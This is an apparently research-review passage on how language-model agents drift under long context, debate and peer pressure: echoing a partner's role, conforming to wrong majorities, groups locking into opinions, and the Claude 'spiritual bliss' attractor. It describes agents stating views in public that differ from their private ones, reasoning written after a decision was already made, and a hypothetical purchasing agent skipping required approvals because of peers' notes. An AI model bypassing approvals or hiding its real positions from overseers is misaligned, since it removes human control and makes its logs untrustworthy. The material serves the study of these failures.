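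A model's manner can also change without any change in the internal measure of persona described earlier. When the researchers pushed Qwen 3 32B's activations back toward the assistant end of the Assistant Axis, its answers did not become more reserved.

### Views after long reading

A model's stated views can also change, and here the content of the text matters more. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked six models 51 political questions, on subjects such as gun control and banning single-use plastics. They then had the models read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures and asked the questions again. The share of answers that changed ranged from 6.7% for GPT-OSS-120B to 27.2% for Grok 4. The models moved toward the politics of whatever they had read. They moved further after conservative texts, probably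 because most of their first answers were progressive, which left more room to move in the conservative direction.

In the experiment, Grok 4 only read these texts in its context, and its weights did not change. However, AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), a summary by the paper's first author, describes the model as "trained" on them.

For conservative texts, the shift grew as the amount of reading increased from 5,000 to 20,000 and then 80,000 tokens. For progressive texts, it tended to come early or not at all. The coding sessions showed no such growth. One possible reason is that a book of political philosophy argues for the same position throughout, whereas debugging doesn't promote any view. If so, a long log of mixed work poses less risk to the purchasing agent than a shorter one filled with arguments for the same view.

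A model that reads a long argument and changes its mind may simply be responding to evidence. The researchers tested this by masking the sentences most related to each question. With 200 such sentences hidden, Grok 4's views shifted as much after it read a selection of conservative texts as they had when nothing was hidden. Much of the shift seems to come from the text's overall slant, which resembles the finding that shuffled coding sessions have the same effect as intact ones.

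The models' stated answers shifted less when they searched for material and took notes themselves, with between 1.7% and 10.8% of answers changing. The researchers think this is because research agents collect short excerpts and summaries, so less of the original text enters the context.

The study has no control arm with neutral reading, so some of the changed answers could be due to chance. Only 1.7% of GPT-5's answers changed after research, so chance cannot have changed many of them. The other models had higher rates, so chance could have changed more of their answers.

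### When an agent takes its partner's role

An agent in conversation with another agent can start echoing, which means it abandons its own role and speaks or acts as its partner would. This failure does not appear in the solo sessions. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) set up negotiations between a customer agent and a seller agent, each with its own instructions, tools and private goals. They ran more than 2,500 conversations about hotel rooms, cars and industrial supplies, with a smaller test on medical advice. In one conversation, the customer agent told the hotel that it had saved the offer for them and asked whether it could help with anything else. In another, a buyer looking for battery cells wrote the supplier a formal sales proposal with a unit price.

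The rates for customer agents varied widely by model:

| Customer's model | Conversations with echoing |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64–73%, depending on the product |
| GPT-4o | 58% for cars, 25% for hotels, 17% for supplies |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% on average |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.1% on average |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–13%, depending on the product |
| GPT-5 | 2–10%, depending on the product |

Echoing persisted despite more reasoning or a firmer prompt. Reasoning models echoed in about 33% of conversations at low, medium and high effort, compared with 38% for models without reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash still echoed in more than 60% of conversations when its instructions stressed that it represented only the customer. The researchers looked for echoing only in negotiations that had ended in a deal, so the usual measure of success would not have detected any of these cases.

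GPT-4o flagged echoing in the conversations, and its labels matched those of human reviewers on 91% of a sample of 150. On another sample, GPT-4o flagged echoing in 28% of conversations, while three other models flagged it in 38% to 46%. The ranking of the tested models is therefore more reliable than their exact echoing rates.

Echoing typically began around an agent's seventh or eighth turn, which Shekkizhar and colleagues read as a sign that the agent's instructions lose influence as the conversation gets longer. But conversations with echoing lasted 9.6 turns on average, so echoing tended to begin near the end, when the two sides were confirming the deal. It may have begun then because customers and sellers say similar things when they confirm a deal. Testing the same closing step after two turns and after twenty would separate the effect of conversation length from that of the closing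 step.

It is also unclear how much of this is copying. Customer agents echoed more often than seller agents did, and the researchers suspect that training gives models far more practice at serving people than at being served. A customer agent that offers further help may be reverting to its usual role as an assistant, which resembles its partner's role. Pairing it with a partner that behaves nothing like an assistant would show whether it is copying or reverting.

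### Losing track of who said what

Some echoing turns out to depend on how the software presents the conversation. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, had a "client" agent with an invented persona, including an age, an occupation and an emotional state, seek advice from a "responder" agent. Before the conversation they asked the client about its concerns, emotions and motivations, and they repeated the questions at intervals. An embedding model turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, E, and the drift at turn t was

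drift(t) = 1 − cos(E(answer before), E(answer at turn t))

The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, so an unchanged answer gives a drift of 0. In conversations of up to 20 messages between two copies of GPT-4o-mini, drift grew gradually on all three subjects. Some of that drift is appropriate, since a worried client who receives good advice should sound less worried at the end.

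Luo and Laban then changed only the labels on the conversation history. In the standard version, both agents' lines carry general role labels. In the new version, the history given to each agent marks which lines are its own and which are its partner's. The new labels reduced drift modestly in most tests. On emotions, for instance, GPT-4o-mini's average drift fell by 0.042.

The effect on echoing was far larger. With standard labels, human annotators found echoing in 82% of the conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini, and in 9% to 63% for the other eight pairings of models. With the new labels, they found none in any pairing. GPT-4o-mini was the client most prone to echoing whichever model it talked to, so the choice of client model mattered more than the choice of partner.

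If relabeling the same kind of conversation removes echoing, many of these agents had lost track of which messages were theirs rather than come to share their partner's outlook. Confused labels probably do not explain every case, since each agent in the negotiation study already kept its own version of the conversation. Even so, when Shekkizhar and colleagues made agents state their role in every message, echoing fell to 9% across the GPT and Claude models they tested.

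The risk for the purchasing agent comes from its summaries. If compaction turns "the delivery agent sent an urgent order before approval" into "urgent orders went out before approval," the purchasing agent could mistake a peer's shortcut for its own established practice.

### Two copies of Claude

Conversations can drift much further when the agents have no task, unlike those in the negotiations. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a 2025 report on its pre-release tests of the model, describes 200 open-ended, 30-turn conversations between two copies of it. In 90% to 100% of them, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They moved on to effusive thanks and then to spiritual and poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji (one conversation contained 2,725 spirals)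 or near-empty messages. Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and says it did not train the model to do it.

This change did grow with exposure. When the copies could end the conversation at any time, they stopped after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other but had not reached the spiritual stage. Giving the model a task made that stage rarer but did not prevent it. In automated safety tests that assigned the model a job or role, about 13% of interactions reached the spiritual stage within 50 turns.

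The blog post *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (Astral Codex Ten) attributes the pattern to a slight bias that grows because each copy builds on what the other has just written. If each message emphasized a theme 10% more than the one before, the emphasis would grow about 17-fold over 30 messages (1.1³⁰), although no single reply would look odd. In the pull-and-anchor equation, each copy is a peer that keeps moving. A partner who kept returning to an unrelated subject, such as invoices, would stop the growth.

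Conversations between later Claude models end up on other topics. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a repeat of the experiment with seven models, again with 200 conversations of 30 turns each. According to *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an online summary of those tests, consciousness was the most common main topic for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72% of conversations) and Opus 4 (about 35%). The figure for Opus 4 is lower than in 2025 because it counts only the main topic, not every conversation that touched on consciousness. Opus 4.6 mostly discussed performativity (about 46%), and Haiku 4.5 mostly discussed the conversation itself (about 50%).

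For Mythos Preview, the most common topic was uncertainty, at 50%. *Section 7*, a page of the same online summary, reports that 55% of the model's conversations ended in coherent loops about the conversation itself, without the collapse into emoji. So the way these conversations end varies by model, but pairs of copies still tend to fall into self-referential talk when they have no other task.

### What a partner adds

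Geng and colleagues come closest to measuring both halves, since they also had four of their models debate. Two assistants from different companies took opposite sides and tried to convince each other over ten rounds. They debated moral dilemmas and borderline safety requests that one model would accept and the other refuse. The table gives the share of stated answers that changed and the share of choices that changed when the model had to act, for instance by picking a tool.

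| Model | Answers, after reading | Answers, after debate | Actions, after reading | Actions, after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 54.7% | 10.1% | 40.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4% | 24.9% | 17.8% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.2% | 44.4% | 9.1% | 23.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7% | 24.4% | 15.6% | 17.8% |

The share of GPT-5's stated answers that changed was 41 percentage points higher after debate than after reading. This difference can't all be attributed to the debate partner. The reading tests used political questions, while the debates used moral and safety questions, on which a model's answers may be easier to change. The model also spent ten rounds writing its own arguments, which stayed in its context. And because the partner was instructed to persuade, the result is at best partial evidence about ordinary contact between agents.

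The researchers also varied the length of the exchange, exposing GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 to between two and ten rounds of one-sided persuasion. The models' stated answers changed mostly in the early rounds, while their actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer. Measuring only stated opinions would have revealed the early shift but missed the gradual drift in actions.

The other studies each tested models either with a second agent or without one, but not both. Ding and colleagues used no second agent, while one was always present in the negotiations, the persona tests, the conversations between copies of Claude, and the older experiment in which one chatbot began to follow its partner's instructions. No study here has compared the same model's answers to the same questions after equally long contexts with and without a second agent.

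There is still some reason to think that a conversation partner adds to drift. Models in long coding sessions kept their identity, while agents in conversation sometimes swapped roles. But those agents were playing customers and clients, roles that a prompt had assigned minutes earlier, and a model may abandon such a role more easily than the assistant persona it acquired in training. The conversations between copies of Claude avoid that problem because neither copy was assigned a role. However, they had no control, such as one copy writing 30 diary entries or talking to a program that gives the same neutral replies every time.

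Researchers could run the missing experiment fairly easily by forking a real session. They would add a week of peers' notes to one copy and the same amount of ordinary work text to the other, then question both. Meaningless filler would be a poor substitute for the work text, because it leaves out the shift that work itself produces. For example, an agent might score 2.4 after filler, 1.7 after ordinary work and 1.6 after work that includes peers' notes. Researchers who used filler as the baseline would attribute a drop of 0.8 to the peers, when the peers had caused only 0.1 of it.

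## Do agents change their minds because their peers disagree?

Researchers have measured peer influence most closely in short exchanges about questions with a known answer, where they can run the same agent with and without its peers. Agents do change their answers because of what peers write, but less often than raw counts of changed answers suggest. Most of the change happens at once rather than gradually.

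### How a debate works

Multi-agent debate is a method for getting better answers from language models by having several of them read one another's work and revise their own. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, describe the standard procedure. Each agent first answers the question alone and explains its reasoning. In every later round, it receives the question again, together with its own last response and those of the other agents:

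response(i, t) = model i applied to (question, others' responses from round t − 1, response(i, t − 1))

After the last round, the group's answer is the one that most agents gave.

The usual prompt presents the other agents' reasoning as "additional advice" and requests "an updated answer," so the agent is invited to reconsider. The purchasing agent gets no such invitation when it reads its shared folder.

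Debate can make answers worse. Wynn and colleagues tested ten groups of models on common-sense questions, and every group was less accurate after debating than it would have been by simply voting on its first answers, though some of the drops were under one percentage point. The models in these groups were small or are now old.

### The unanimous majority

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was the same length as a standard line, after several others in the room had answered. The others were working with Asch, and on most trials they all gave the same wrong answer. The task was so easy that when people gave that answer too, social pressure was the likely reason.

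Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, turned this into BenchForm, a benchmark of conformity in language models. It has 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions and five protocols. The conformity rate is the share of questions a model gets right alone but wrong with peers:

conformity rate = (right alone and wrong with peers) / (right alone)

The rates below are averages over five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B.

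| Protocol | What the six peers do | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | There are no peers | (baseline) |
| Correct guidance | All give the right answer | (not applicable) |
| Wrong guidance | All give the same wrong answer | 23.5% |
| Trust | Right in earlier rounds, wrong in the last | 31.3% |
| Doubt | Wrong in earlier rounds, right in the last | 47.2% |

The highest figure comes from the doubt protocol, in which the peers end up right. A model that makes a mistake there has moved away from its peers, so the figure does not measure conformity in the ordinary sense. The model may have learned to discount their answers, or it may be imitating the wrong answers in its context.

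The trust protocol offers some evidence that peers' influence grows with exposure. Llama 3 70B adopted its peers' wrong answer on 33.9% of questions after one earlier round and on 44.4% after five. But the peers had been right in every earlier round, so the increase was in how often the model accepted a single, final wrong answer.

Current models also conform, though selectively. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) had six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, fill a blank in a sentence 100 times to learn which words each preferred. They then asked each model multiple-choice questions, either alone or after a list of "participants" who had all picked the word the model chose less often.

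With ten participants, the models chose the group's word 49 percentage points more often if they had regularly used it themselves, 30 points more often if they had never used it but it was close in meaning to their favorite, and no more often if it was far from their favorite in meaning. For words the models had regularly used, the increase ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Going from five participants to ten made little difference.

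Several words can fit such a blank, so a model loses little by giving way. But Rajasekaran and Vasileiou point out that a series of small, plausible steps might move a model far from its original position. The purchasing agent would probably ignore a note saying that approval is no longer needed, but it might accept that approval for a late order can wait until morning, and later that it can wait until Monday. The study did not test such a sequence, because every trial was a new chat.

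### Asked again, shown an answer, given an argument

Models often change an answer simply because someone asks again. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. BenchForm can mistake these changes for peer influence because it attributes the whole difference between a model's answers with and without peers to the peers.

Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 exam questions. The researchers kept the 1,040 questions on which the copies disagreed, which gave 5,200 agent-question pairs. Each agent then answered again in three separate runs, each starting from its own first answer. In one run it reconsidered with no information about its peers, in another it saw only their answers, and in the third it saw their answers and reasoning.

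| What it took to change the answer | Cases | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being asked again | 1,923 | 37.8% | 23.5% | 38.7% |
| Seeing peers' bare answers | 960 | 36.4% | 30.7% | 32.9% |
| Reading peers' reasoning | 487 | 30.0% | 34.1% | 35.9% |

Each row leaves out agents that had already changed their answer under a milder condition, and the last two rows count only switches to an answer that a peer had given.

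When the researchers asked the agents again without peers, 37% of the answers changed. Of the agents that kept their answer, 29.3% switched to a peer's answer after seeing it. After exposure to peers' bare answers, 47% of answers changed. Without the run that had no peers, the researchers could have called all of those changes conformity, but only 39% of them met their stricter test.

The 487 agents that needed an argument to switch answers were slightly more likely to abandon a right answer than to correct a wrong one. Agents that were easy to correct had already switched in one of the other runs, so this result doesn't show that arguments are useless.

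These rates come from questions on which copies of one older model disagreed, where its answers were least stable. The rates also vary between models. When asked again, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. The wording of the request also matters. In a separate test, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider.

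Hao and colleagues gave one peer a fixed wrong answer and varied only how the peer presented it, to find out what an argument adds.

| The peer's message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Plus a claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Plus general text that solves nothing | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Plus plausible wrong reasoning about the question | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

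The figures are the shares of cases in which the model adopted the wrong answer. The researchers chose questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead, so the shares are a poor guide to ordinary debates, but the rows can still be compared. Specific but false reasoning persuaded all three models more than a bare answer did. Empty text persuaded only GPT-4o, and it made DeepSeek more resistant.

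### Influence without a speaker

A model that changes its answer after reading peers' messages might have done so even if the same text had not been attributed to anyone. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) tested this on six open models. Each model answered a question, read a short inserted text and answered again. In the main conditions, the text stated the same wrong answer six times, and only its attribution varied.

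| Text before the second answer | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| Wrong answer six times, no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same, from "Person 1," "Person 2" and so on | 57.4% |
| The same, from named people in a conversational tone | 66.8% |
| The same, from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

Hu and Qu call the 66.5% a speaker-free floor, meaning the rate when the text names no speaker. Even attributing the text to an expert panel raised the rate by only 13 points, and labeling the speakers simply as people lowered it. When the text named an option that did not exist, only 15.2% of right answers became wrong, so the effect depended largely on the text naming a real option. When the repeated answer was correct, it fixed 63.1% of wrong answers.

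A change that happens just as often without peers is not conformity. By that standard, most of what a typical benchmark counts as conformity is a response to repeated text. Hiding who wrote each note would therefore not protect the purchasing agent from this effect, but removing duplicates might, since repeating one line could persuade models more than adding new speakers did.

The size of the floor in current agents is uncertain because the six models tested had only 1.5 to 9 billion weights and answered without reasoning first. Six identical lines is also a lot of repetition, and a careful agent with time to reason might notice that a sentence with no source keeps appearing.

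### What strengthens or weakens the pull

Models' answers still depend somewhat on who appears to be speaking. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open models a wrong answer from seven peers, who were labeled as members of the model's own group or another one. The groups were AI systems and humans, different model families, or "Blue" and "Green", and even the meaningless color labels had an effect. The models adopted the wrong answer in 13.3% of cases with no labels, 16.7% when the peers belonged to their own group and 7.6% when they did not.

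In Asch's experiments, one ally who gave the right answer cut people's conformity from about 32% to 5.5%, but a single ally did not help the models. A correct ally from the same group as the majority had almost no effect, and one from outside that group raised the rate at which models followed their own group's mistake from 16.7% to 21.4%. Asking the models to reason before answering halved their conformity to unlabeled peers, to 6.7%, and removed most of the effects of group labels.

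Hao and colleagues gave GPT-4o four peers and varied how many were right. The model's accuracy rose from 5.6% with no correct peers to 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two, and 89.2% with three. An agent whose peers all share its bad habit is therefore less likely to recover than one in a divided group.

Whether an agent can see its own earlier answer may matter more than who its peers are. In *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026), three scripted peers contradicted an agent's correct answer. Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8% of questions when it could see its earlier answer, and on 89% when the researchers replaced that answer with the words "answer submitted." This change also raised the rate in Qwen3.6-27B, from 39% to 73%, and in a Gemma model, from 25% to 36%, but lowered it in a Llama model, from 90% to 71%.

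Mislabeling a peer's response as the agent's own has a similar effect. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) tested this without changing the response's text. In three models, the relabeling multiplied the odds of choosing that response's answer over the competing one by between 2.1 and 3.7. Moving the text elsewhere in the prompt had almost no effect.

Both results matter for long sessions, because compaction can drop an agent's own earlier decisions or leave unclear who made them. If a summary keeps the peers' remarks about urgent orders but not the purchasing agent's reasons for asking for approval, the agent may accept an argument it had already rejected.

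Choosing a larger model does not reliably protect against peer influence. In BenchForm, larger versions of Qwen2 were more independent. In the 72-billion-parameter version, 57.6% of right answers survived both the trust and the doubt protocol, compared with 19.6% in the 7-billion-parameter version. But among the smaller Qwen2.5 models that Hu and Qu tested, larger versions were more susceptible. These experiments measured different things, so an operator would have to test the particular model.

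### When changing an answer is reasonable

An agent that never changed its answer would be a poor colleague. Suppose every agent is right 60% of the time on questions with two options, and three peers independently contradict one agent. The chance that the lone agent is right is

0.6 × 0.4³ / (0.6 × 0.4³ + 0.4 × 0.6³) ≈ 31%

so it should switch. But if the three peers always make the same mistakes, they count as one, and the chance is 50%. Copies of one model are closer to the second case than their number suggests.

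There is good evidence that agents can correct one another. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025), teams of agents worked on logic puzzles about characters who tell the truth, lie or may do either. On puzzles with four characters, 35% of individual agents had a fully correct solution before debate, and 77% did after it. Agents that followed arguments another model rated as sound ended up right more than 90% of the time.

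Some of that gain may have come from something other than persuasion. The agents discussed the characters one by one, and Wu and colleagues did not test whether working through the same steps alone would also have helped. Easy puzzles are also likely to produce both sound arguments and right answers.

Results with a control are more modest but still partly favorable. Hao and colleagues found that when at least one peer had the right answer, GPT-4o agents that were wrong adopted it about 40% of the time after reading their peers' reasoning, while agents that were right switched to a wrong answer about 32% of the time. They adjusted these figures for how many peers supported the agent's first answer. But the group's majority vote was right on the same share of all questions, 77.35%, whether the agents read one another's reasoning or reconsidered alone.

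Agents are least likely to be right when their peers are wrong. When the majority was wrong in the puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Flash ended up with the right answer in 34% of cases, GPT-5-mini in 30% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 3.6%. The two more capable models could resist a shared mistake, but usually did not.

### Early decisions and hardened agreement

Batra and colleagues examined when agents change their answers. Three copies of one model debated, while in a control arm the copies reconsidered for the same number of rounds without seeing one another's responses. The researchers then revisited the responses in which an agent had changed its answer. They stopped the agent just after it read the round's message, before it wrote any reasoning, and made it answer immediately.

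In Qwen3.5-9B, this forced answer already matched the eventual new answer for 65.4% of the changes made in debate, compared with 22.3% of those made alone. The figures were 52.4% in debate and 35.4% alone for a Llama model, and 48.5% and 12.6% for a Gemma model. In many cases, then, the agent wrote its reasoning after the decision, and that reasoning may not explain it. An investigator who reads the purchasing agent's log may likewise not learn why it skipped an approval.

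The peers' reasoning did have an effect. When the researchers showed Qwen either the peers' answers or their reasoning, the reasoning accounted for 69% of the combined influence.

Further rounds mostly make the group's agreement firmer. After twelve rounds, between 94% and 99% of groups that had started out divided were unanimous, compared with about 36% in the control arm. By then few agents were still changing their answers. Most of the groups that split two to one at the start and became unanimous within three rounds adopted the view of the initial pair, whether or not it was right. (A larger population can also tip toward a view that few of its members began with.)

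Batra and colleagues expressed the loss of independence as a number of effective voters:

effective voters = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the agents' errors. The group is worth three voters if the agents make mistakes independently (ρ = 0) and one if they are always right or wrong together (ρ = 1). After twelve rounds of debate, the group was worth between 1.02 and 1.07 voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 in the control arm. Even after three rounds, groups that had debated agreed unanimously on a wrong answer more often, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points.

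This pattern looks more like an early shift that then stays fixed than like gradual drift. Once all three agents agree, no dissenting peer is left to change their views further. Long-running agents differ because their peers keep encountering new situations and writing new messages, which a debate about one fixed question cannot reproduce.

### Stated and held positions

Agents' messages to one another can be a poor guide to the answers they keep. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three models, including GPT-5.6 versions and Qwen3.8-27B, debate 50 opinion questions. With each reply, a model also recorded how far it agreed with its peer and which answer it now chose, but the other models saw only the reply.

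Models strongly agreed with their peer in 71% to 96% of replies when told to be friendly, and in 10% to 19% when told to be hostile. But their last choice matched their first in 92% to 97% of comparisons.

The models often agreed from the start, which left little reason to switch, so Qian secretly told one model to oppose its partner. The two then disagreed far more often, but the partner changed its choice in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in the natural debates. Qwen's endorsement of its earlier reasoning did weaken by 1.2 points on a seven-point scale, compared with neutral filler, so an argument can weaken a model's support for its reasons without changing its choice.

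GPT-5 was much less stable in the ten-round debates described earlier, which used different questions and a partner instructed to persuade it. A debater's stability therefore depends on the question and the partner as well as the model.

Agents can also express different views in public and in private. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026), agents publicly endorsed a bill but privately cited its weak enforcement as a reason to oppose it. They were also more willing to admit in private that opposition could strain working relationships. Counting public endorsements would overstate how persuaded these agents were.

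Agents can also privately accept a claim that they don't endorse in public. *Believed but Not Said* (2026) describes discussions in which a false claim spread while researchers questioned the agents outside the chat. In more than half of the turns in which an agent privately gave the false answer, its public message hedged on the claim or ignored it. When the researchers asked for the agents' own view instead of a view based on the discussion, the share giving the false answer in the final round fell only from 58.8% to 53.1%, so most of these agents were not just summarizing the group's opinion.

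Agents' private answers can also change in some groups and not in others. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), six agents, three on each side of a policy question, debated for three rounds and answered a private survey after each round. In the GPT-6 Sol groups where any agent changed sides, 47% of the agents did.

How researchers ask for a private view may affect the result. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) asks agents for a private and a public answer in the same prompt, which could suggest to them that the two should differ.

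Ni and Zou studied this by reading the model's activations instead of asking the agent. They used questions with an unstated intermediate step. To name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, for example, a model must first work out that the country is Spain. They checked whether that intermediate fact was still present in the activations when the agent gave the majority's wrong answer. In three of four models, it was present at a level well above that of an unrelated fact. Strengthening the intermediate fact restored the original answer in up to 41% of cases in one Qwen model and 19% in another, compared with 8% and 9% when they strengthened an unrelated fact.

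This shows that an agent can give in without losing the knowledge it needs to answer correctly. It doesn't prove that the agents still believed their first answer, because a model can work out the intermediate fact again from the question. In Qwen3.5-4B, however, the trace of that fact weakened over repeated rounds of pressure. Among agents that gave in every time, it fell from 0.86 in the first round to 0.54 in the third, where 0 means the fact was no more present than an unrelated one.

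### From a changed answer to drift

All of these private measurements come from agents that still had the discussion in their context or were still taking part in it, so they don't show what an agent does after the debate is over and its text is gone. An agent with no memory would return to its baseline, so conformity becomes lasting drift only if the agent's records preserve it.

The agent's own statement is one such record. In Qian's debates, before Qwen3.8-27B had stated an answer, it assigned an average probability of 46% to the option it later chose. Once its answer was in the context, that probability was 93%. Those were mostly answers it had chosen for itself, but if a concession works the same way, an agent that gives in once will then defend its new position, which becomes its anchor in the pull-and-anchor model.

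A stored measure of confidence could let small effects accumulate. *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion* (2025) gave agents a written record of how strongly they held a belief, starting at 5. As a group argued with them, the strength usually fell step by step, and agents mainly changed the belief itself once the strength reached 1 or 2. Someone watching only the answers would have seen no change for several rounds and then a sudden one. However, GPT-4o-mini rarely changed its recorded strength.

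Shared records can also keep a claim in circulation. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), some agents spread a fabricated claim and then withdraw, while honest agents continue. An honest agent that accepts the claim stores its interpretation in memory and publishes a supporting article that others can find by searching. This design tests whether a belief persists after the agents that introduced it have left. But because memory, articles and honest peers all remain, it cannot show which of them preserves the belief.

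A direct test with the purchasing agent would start with an ordinary discussion among the company's agents about urgent orders. The researchers would then compact the session into a summary, remove the peers and give three copies of the purchasing agent the same new orders. The first copy would keep the full summary, the second would keep a summary that left out its own concessions, and the third would have no record of the discussion. If only the first copy skipped approvals, the record of its concessions would have turned a momentary concession into drift.

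## When does a group of agents settle on an opinion its members would not hold alone?

An agent that gives way to its peers and keeps no record of doing so should return to its baseline once they are gone. But a group can hold a position even if none of its members remember the past, because each member reads the others' current opinions.

### Fifty agents without memory

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of 50 agents running on the same model. Each agent held one of two opinions, such as "renewable energy" or "fossil fuels." At each step, the program picked one agent at random, showed it a shuffled list of the other 49 agents with their opinions, and told it to reply with the opinion it wanted to support. The prompt contained no arguments, reward for agreeing or instruction to follow the majority,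 and it left out the agent's own previous opinion.

The experiments used nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. Most pairs were political, and six were trivial, such as pizza versus pasta. Models that can reason before answering ran with reasoning turned off or set to its minimum.

One pair of opinions was "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification." When groups running on Gemma 3 27B started evenly split, they always moved to the first opinion. When 70% of the agents started on the second, some runs ended on each side. When 90% did, nearly every run ended on the second. Only the starting split differed between these conditions, since the agents and prompt were the same.

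The researchers call this collective misalignment, whether or not the opinion is wrong or harmful. The term means only that the group ended up with a different opinion than it would reach from an even start.

### The majority-and-bias model

Let m be the group's lean, which is the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second. It is 1 if everyone holds the first opinion, 0 if the group is evenly split, and −1 if everyone holds the second. For almost every model and pair, the chance that an agent picked the first opinion followed an S-shaped curve:

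P(m) = ½[1 + tanh β(m + h)]

Tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly the majority pulls the agent. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and at high values it nearly always joins the majority. The number h measures the model's own bias. An agent with h = 0.2 is undecided when 60% of the group holds the opinion it disfavors.

To find where the group stops moving, score the first opinion as +1 and the second as −1. The average score of an agent that has just chosen is P − (1 − P), or 2P − 1, which equals tanh β(m + h). If this is higher than m, new choices push the group up, and if it is lower, they push the group down. The group rests where the two are equal:

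m = tanh β(m + h)

If h is positive, there is always a resting point on the favored side. There may also be one on the other side, where the group is stuck with the opinion its members disfavor. As h grows, this second resting point eventually disappears. Just before it does, the curve tanh β(m + h) only touches the line m, so the two have the same slope. The line's slope is 1. The curve's slope is β(1 − tanh² β(m + h)), which is β(1 − m²) at a resting point. Setting this equal to 1 gives m = −s, where s = √(1 − 1/β). Putting −s into the resting equation gives the largest bias at which the group can still get stuck:

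h_c = s − artanh(s)/β

Here artanh is the inverse of tanh. If β is 1 or less, the majority's pull is too weak to trap the group, whatever the bias.

With illustrative values of β = 2 and h = 0.2, s is about 0.71, artanh(s) is about 0.88, and h_c is about 0.27. The bias h is below the boundary h_c, so this group can get stuck.

| Share of the group on the favored opinion | Chance that the next agent picks it | Where the group goes |
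|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69% | Toward the favored opinion |
| 40% | 50% | Toward the favored opinion |
| 30% | 31% | Toward the favored opinion, slowly |
| 28.5% | 28.5% | Tipping point |
| 25% | 23% | Away from the favored opinion |
| 10% | 8% | Away from the favored opinion |
| 6% | 6% | Nowhere (at rest) |

An agent facing an evenly split group picks its favored opinion 69% of the time. If more than about 71% of the group starts with the other opinion, the group settles near m = −0.87. The same agent then picks its favored opinion about 6% of the time, even though its weights, instructions and bias are unchanged.

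Even an agent that picks one opinion 98% of the time when the group is evenly split could belong to a group that is stuck on the other opinion. This is possible at β = 4, where the boundary rises to about 0.54.

The equation leaves out chance, which matters in small groups. In the worked example, a run of unlikely choices would probably shift a group of 50 away from its settled opinion within a few hundred rounds, where a round averages one choice per agent. This would practically never happen in a group of 500.

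### A state that no member remembers

Physicists call it hysteresis when a system's present state depends on its past. For example, an iron bar can stay magnetized after the magnet that magnetized it is removed. De Marzo and colleagues tested for hysteresis by adding stubborn agents, which never change their opinion, and later removing them.

On the gender pair, 35 stubborn agents moved a group of 50 Gemma agents to the disfavored opinion, and the group kept that opinion after the stubborn agents left. On renewable versus non-renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect, and the group returned to renewable energy once they left.

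The researchers also changed the number of stubborn agents step by step, from 30 on one side to 30 on the other and back. On the gender pair, either opinion could hold the majority at the same number of stubborn agents, depending on the direction of the change. On average across models and pairs, the groups tipped close to where the equation predicted. In some cases, stubborn agents making up less than 10% of the group were enough to tip it.

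A group can be much harder to move off its favored opinion than to move back. With β = 2 and h = 0.2, the researchers' formula predicts that it takes about 20 stubborn agents to move 50 ordinary ones off that opinion and about two to return them to it.

The list of current opinions records the group's past. Each agent reads the list and joins the majority, which helps preserve that majority for the next agent. If a fresh copy replaced one member, it would read the same list and probably make the same choice, so resetting agents one at a time may not reset the group.

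The experiment shows that the opinion persists only in the group. The agents have no memory, so any member taken out of the group would lose the opinion at once. Because the experimenters planted the stubborn agents, the result is only partial evidence about ordinary contact between agents.

### How many opinions are at risk

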